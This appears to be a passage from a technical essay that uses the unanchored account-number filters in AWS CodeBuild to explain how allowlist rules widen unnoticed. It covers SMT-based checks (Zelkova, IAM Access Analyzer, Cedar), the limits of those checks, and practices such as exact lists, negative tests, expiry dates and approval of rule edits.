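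AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to the individual projects' settings and says CodeBuild itself was not at fault. CodeBuild applied the patterns as written. But all four projects at the company that makes the service got this setting wrong, which suggests that its design was partly to blame.

### Why a new match appeared every five days

GitHub numbers its accounts in order. Accounts from 2008 have five-digit numbers and recent ones have nine, so the short numbers of long-standing maintainers keep turning up inside new ones. A six-digit number such as 755743 can sit inside a nine-digit number in four positions:

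| Form | Nine-digit numbers of this form | How they are spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 755743xxx | 1,000 | a single run of 1,000 |
| x755743xx | 900 | nine runs of 100 |
| xx755743x | 900 | 90 runs of ten |
| xxx755743 | 900 | one in every million |

That makes 3,700 in total. The last row determines the usual wait for a new match. Wiz estimated that GitHub creates about 200,000 account numbers a day, or a million every five days. For a seven-digit number, the wait would be about 50 days. A filter that listed several maintainers would match correspondingly more often.

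Before GitHub reached account number 226755743, it had already issued 645 other numbers that contain 755743 and have more than six digits. So unless AWS wrote the filter when every account number still had at most six digits, the filter matched accounts AWS had not meant to approve from its first day. The set of matching accounts then kept growing without anyone editing the filter, while the intended set remained the same handful of maintainers.

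### What AWS changed

AWS added the anchors and revoked the exposed credential on 27 August 2025, two days after Wiz's report. In September it further restricted what a build can reach. AWS also checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake, searched its build and account logs, and found that nobody else had exploited it. AWS was investigating itself, but its finding is plausible because a build started by an unlisted account should be easy to spot in those logs.

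CodeBuild can now also hold a proposal's build until someone approves it in a comment. ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could've caused supply chain chaos* reports that Wiz recommends using this step or starting builds a different way, and anchoring filters if they are still needed. Wiz also recommends giving each project its own credential with as few permissions as possible, which would limit the damage from a bad filter even if no one noticed the fault.

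A list with one number needs only the two anchors, `^` and `$`. A list with more than one number also needs brackets, as in `^(755743|812004)$`. Without the brackets, each anchor applies only to the number beside it, so `^755743|812004$` matches anything that starts with 755743 or ends with 812004.

| Account number | No anchors | Anchors without brackets | Anchors with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
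| 755743 | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| 226755743 | admitted | refused | refused |
| 226812004 | admitted | admitted | refused |
| 755743128 | admitted | admitted | refused |

Someone who tested the half-finished repair only against the account number from Wiz's report would have concluded that it worked.

### Searching for a counterexample

Software can compare two versions of a rule more thoroughly than a person can by reading them. Let O(x) mean that the old rule admits item x, and N(x) that the new rule does. The new rule is no wider than the old one if no x satisfies

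N(x) ∧ ¬O(x),

that is, if nothing passes the new rule and fails the old one. Trying every possible item is usually hopeless. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) works on the formula itself. It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The values it finds are a counterexample, a specific item that the edit would newly let in.

Take the anchored pattern as the old rule and the unanchored one as the new rule, with one listed number. The formula is then

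x contains "755743" and x ≠ "755743".

The solver can return any longer number that contains 755743. Limiting the search to account numbers from 226,000,000 to 226,999,999 leaves exactly one answer, 226755743. Swapping the two rules gives the formula "x = 755743 and x does not contain 755743". No value of x satisfies it, which proves that the repair admitted nobody new.

The same check works for update rules. Suppose a firm automatically adopts plugin releases from one publisher once they are seven days old. An employee proposes to shorten the wait to three days and, in exchange, exclude any release that adds a hook. The employee might sincerely call this a tightening. A solver would return a four-day-old release that adds no hook, which only the new rule admits. If the check were run in the other direction, the solver would return a ten-day-old release that adds a hook, which only the old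 rule admits. Neither rule contains the other, so somebody has to decide whether the exchange is worth it.

### Zelkova and the check for new access

AWS has used this method for years on its customers' access policies, which consist of statements that allow or deny certain people certain actions on certain files or machines. Its tool Zelkova translates the policies into formulas and reports whether one is more permissive than another, less permissive, equivalent, or not comparable. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) illustrates this with a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers.

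The second policy allows everything the first does, and also lets students read the class roster and any stranger read the answers. Its explicit prohibition may still make it look like the more careful of the two.

Missing information can also widen a policy. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that are supposed to accept messages from only one source, `mytopic`. The first requires the source to be `mytopic`. The second uses an operator that checks the source only if the message has one, so a message with no source also gets through. Similarly, the update rule "if a release has a signature, it must be the publisher's" admits every unsigned release.

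Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. Wildcards can make some comparisons extremely hard, so it runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. If none finishes in time, it returns "unknown", which an automatic process has to treat as a failure. AWS services were calling Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day when the paper appeared in 2018. The abstract of *Zelkova*, a later talk by the tool's developers, reports over a billion solver queries a day.

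Customers can use IAM Access Analyzer to run such comparisons on their own edits. In an example from AWS, the existing policy lets employees start and stop only the virtual machines tagged with their own user name. The edited policy drops that condition, and the check for new access returns FAIL. Because the edit makes the policy shorter, someone skimming it could mistake it for tidying up.

A company can build the check into its process for deploying policy edits. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes a process in which edits that meet the company's standards go ahead automatically and the others go back to the developers. This process is itself a standing approval for policy edits that meet those standards.

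### When several policies decide together

An AWS access decision rarely depends on a single policy. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role called Ace that requests to read photos belonging to another AWS account. AWS allows the request if both Ace's account and the photos' owner give permission, and refuses it if only one does. The owner's policy can give permission by naming Ace's account, without mentioning Ace.

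A tool that checked only the photo owner's policy would conclude that Ace had no access. Checking each policy separately and combining the results with "and" doesn't help, because the owner has delegated to the other account the decision about who gets access. Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled the delegation explicitly. Their tool answered 99 per cent of a million requests within 349 milliseconds each, and services inside AWS send it about two million requests a week.

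In a test of about 1,500 combinations of policies, the model agreed with AWS's actual code every time. A separate program that followed AWS's documentation missed two unusual cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. Before that correction, a reviewer who had read the documentation carefully could still have judged those cases wrongly.

Plugin approvals involve a similar chain of decisions, so a check of the firm's own allowlist can't find widening through a marketplace's catalogue.

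### Cedar, a language built for checking

AWS developed Zelkova for an existing policy language, then designed a newer language, Cedar, so that solvers could always analyse it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the language leaves out features, such as general loops, that would make analysis impossible. The paper also gives a pen-and-paper proof that the translation into formulas is sound, meaning that a clean result can be relied on, and complete, meaning that every reported difference is real. Cedar is open source, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation reports accepting it as an early-stage project in October 2025.

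In their example, a to-do list application lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and a separate policy forbids interns to create any. A developer tries to combine the two policies. The solver finds an intern, aaron, who could see his own lists before the change but can't after it. The edit was too narrow, so it would have taken access away from interns but given nobody new access. Checks like this took 75.1 milliseconds on average. That figure comes from small example applications, whereas Zelkova's comes from real use.

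AWS has since released a command-line tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies and classifies the result, for example as equivalent or more permissive. Cedar was made to decide who may do what in an application, but a firm could also write its update rules in it, with the update bot as the user and "adopt" as the action.

### What a proof leaves open

A solver can show that a new rule is no wider than an old one, but the old one may have been wrong. If the AWS filters lacked anchors from the start, every later comparison with the previous version would have passed. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to compare the pattern with a separate statement of what AWS intended, such as a plain list of maintainers. Customers find such statements hard to write. *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), the abstract of a talk on Access Analyzer, lists getting users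 to specify correctness as one of the problems the tool's developers had to work through.

The comparison also holds only for one state of the world at a time. If N and O are the new and old rules, the solver proves that

N(t) ⊆ O(t) for every t,

where N(t) and O(t) are the sets they admit at time t. It doesn't prove that N(t+1) ⊆ O(t). A rule that never changes is always equivalent to itself, however many new accounts come to match it.

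Cutler and colleagues give an example of this in the to-do application. One policy lets anyone in a list's group of readers see that list. When the list's owner adds the team of interns to the group, aaron, an intern, gains access, although no policy has changed. That access was intended. But if a rule admits "the commit that tag `v1` points to", an attacker can change what the rule admits by moving the tag, and comparing versions of the rule's text won't reveal the change.

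A proof also depends on an accurate model of how the real system applies the rule. A checker that assumed CodeBuild required exact matches would have found the AWS filters safe. The proof also assumes that the facts about each item are correct. If a rule admits releases from a certain publisher, the solver cannot detect an intruder using that publisher's account.

### Exact lists and refusal by default

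The simplest defence against an over-broad pattern is to avoid patterns. A filter that checked for exact account numbers would have admitted only the listed maintainers, whatever numbers GitHub issued later. Someone would have to edit the list whenever a maintainer joined or left, and Wiz acknowledges that such lists are cumbersome to maintain, but for a handful of maintainers this is little work. A list of every acceptable package version would be much harder to keep up to date, which is why firms write rules instead.

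Where a rule language offers patterns, exact matching should be the default. In CodeBuild's filters, the author gets the broader match by leaving characters out, and people are bad at noticing omissions. Exact lists don't help, however, when someone steals a listed account.

Refusal by default admits an item only if some condition explicitly allows it. This keeps out cases nobody thought of, such as a new type of component or a release with missing data. Cedar works this way, and a prohibition in Cedar overrides any permission. However, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. This is safe when the policy is a permission, because the item stays out, but ignoring a prohibition can let in an item that should have been blocked. For example, if a firm forbids releases whose malware scan failed, and a release arrives with no scan result, the prohibition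 could produce an error and another policy could then admit the release. Cedar's validator is designed to catch most such mistakes beforehand, if the firm runs it.

The software that enforces a rule can fail too. AWS publishes a tool server that lets AI assistants run commands in a customer's AWS account, with an optional policy for blocking or restricting some of them. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) discloses that if the server failed to load the policy's data at startup, it ran commands without checking them against the policy until someone restarted it. The server had modes that refuse commands after such a failure, but customers had to switch them on. AWS fixed the fault in version 1.3.47. The permissions on the customer's AWS credentials still applied, so a customer who had given the assistant read-only access was protected anyway.

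### Items that the rule must refuse

People who write a rule usually test it on things it should admit. The AWS filters would have passed that test, since the real maintainers could start builds. Only a test with an account that CodeBuild should refuse could have shown that the filters matched too much.

A program can generate such accounts from the list. For 755743 it could try 1755743, 7557431 and 17557431, which add a digit before the number, after it, and on both sides. If CodeBuild admitted any of them, the pattern would need repair. This set would also have caught the pattern with anchors but no brackets, because 7557431 starts with a listed number. For an update rule, the firm could include a release one day short of the minimum age, one with no signature, and one from a publisher whose name is one letter different from an approved one.

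Such tests catch only the mistakes somebody has thought of, whereas a solver covers every item its formula can describe. But the tests can run against the live system, so they still work when the solver's model of that system is wrong. They are worth repeating after each update to the software that enforces the rule, because a new version may interpret the same text differently.

A solver can also check a whole class of forbidden items. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* includes a command that tests whether a policy allows access the customer has specified as forbidden. Backes and colleagues do something similar with a "boundary policy", an upper limit on what any policy may allow. In their example, the university wants files to be readable only from its own network. The boundary policy allows reading from that network and every other kind of action from anywhere, so a comparison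 fails only if a policy permits reading from outside. A firm could write a boundary for its update rules once, such as "never adopt a release less than a day old", and test every later version against it. Because the boundary stays fixed, this test catches gradual loosening that comparisons with the previous version might miss.

### Expiry dates and head counts

An expiry date makes someone review a rule again, which can catch changes in the rule's circumstances that a solver or a fixed set of tests would not reliably detect. AWS's policy language already supports conditions on date and time. With a new match for one six-digit number at least every five days, a 90-day approval would match at least 18 unintended account numbers before renewal, and a five-year approval would match at least 365.

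Renewal is useful only if the person sees more than the rule's text, which hasn't changed since the first day. They should see what the rule has admitted since the last renewal and, where possible, everything it would admit now. They also need a reminder well before the date, because a rule that lapses unnoticed may hold back security fixes. Extending a rule also widens it. If the old rule ends on 31 December and the new one a year later, a solver comparing them will return a release dated 1 January, which only the new rule admits. So a firm that automatically accepts only edits that narrow a rule will always need a person to renew an approval.

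A limit on the number of items admitted would have caught the AWS mistake, even if no one involved understood regular expressions. A filter that lists five people should match five accounts. A program with access to GitHub's account numbers would have found that the AWS filter matched hundreds of accounts.

AWS applies a related idea when it decides whether a policy gives access to the public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that a policy should refer to a limited number of trusted entities, such as particular accounts or networks, and that AWS treats any broader access as public. The choice of what to count matters because an ordinary office network may have 256 internet addresses, and counting each one separately could make a harmless policy look public.

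A firm can also cap how many updates its bot adopts in an hour. A cap might have helped a firm that used many of TanStack's packages, since the attacker released 84 versions within minutes. A firm that used only two or three of the packages would probably have stayed under any reasonable cap. Even a firm that reached the cap would have installed the first few malicious versions.

### Who may change the rule

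Someone who can edit a rule can admit anything, so edits need their own approval, just as a medical device maker needs approval to change its authorised plan. A solver makes this much less work. If it proves that an edit admits nothing new, the edit can take effect automatically. If it finds a counterexample or returns "unknown", someone other than the author reviews the edit, along with any counterexample. A counterexample gives the reviewer a specific question, such as "Should we now accept a four-day-old release from this publisher?", which is easier to answer well than "Does this new pattern look right?"

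Under this arrangement, small automatic edits can't add up to a widening. If each version admits only what the previous version admitted, the hundredth version admits only what the first did. If each version were instead allowed a margin of error relative to the previous one, those margins could add up. Edits that people approve can also add up to a widening, so the approver should also see a comparison with the original rule.

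The check for new access doesn't catch edits that block too much. Deleting every condition for admitting updates would pass because nobody would gain access, but security fixes would stop arriving. Barnett and colleagues describe a tool at Amazon that tests whether a proposed edit to an organisation-wide policy would permit anything that should never be allowed, and whether it would block anything that Amazon's applications need. A firm can copy the second test with a short list of updates that its rule must always admit, including a genuine security fix from each important supplier.

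The approval must also cover everything the rule refers to. In the to-do application, the owner of a list can change its group of readers, and so change who has access without editing a policy. If an update rule admits releases from "approved publishers", whoever maintains that group can widen the rule by adding a name. Changes to the solver's settings, the boundary policy and the test items need approval for the same reason. An employee who can make an edit and delete the test it fails can in effect approve the edit.
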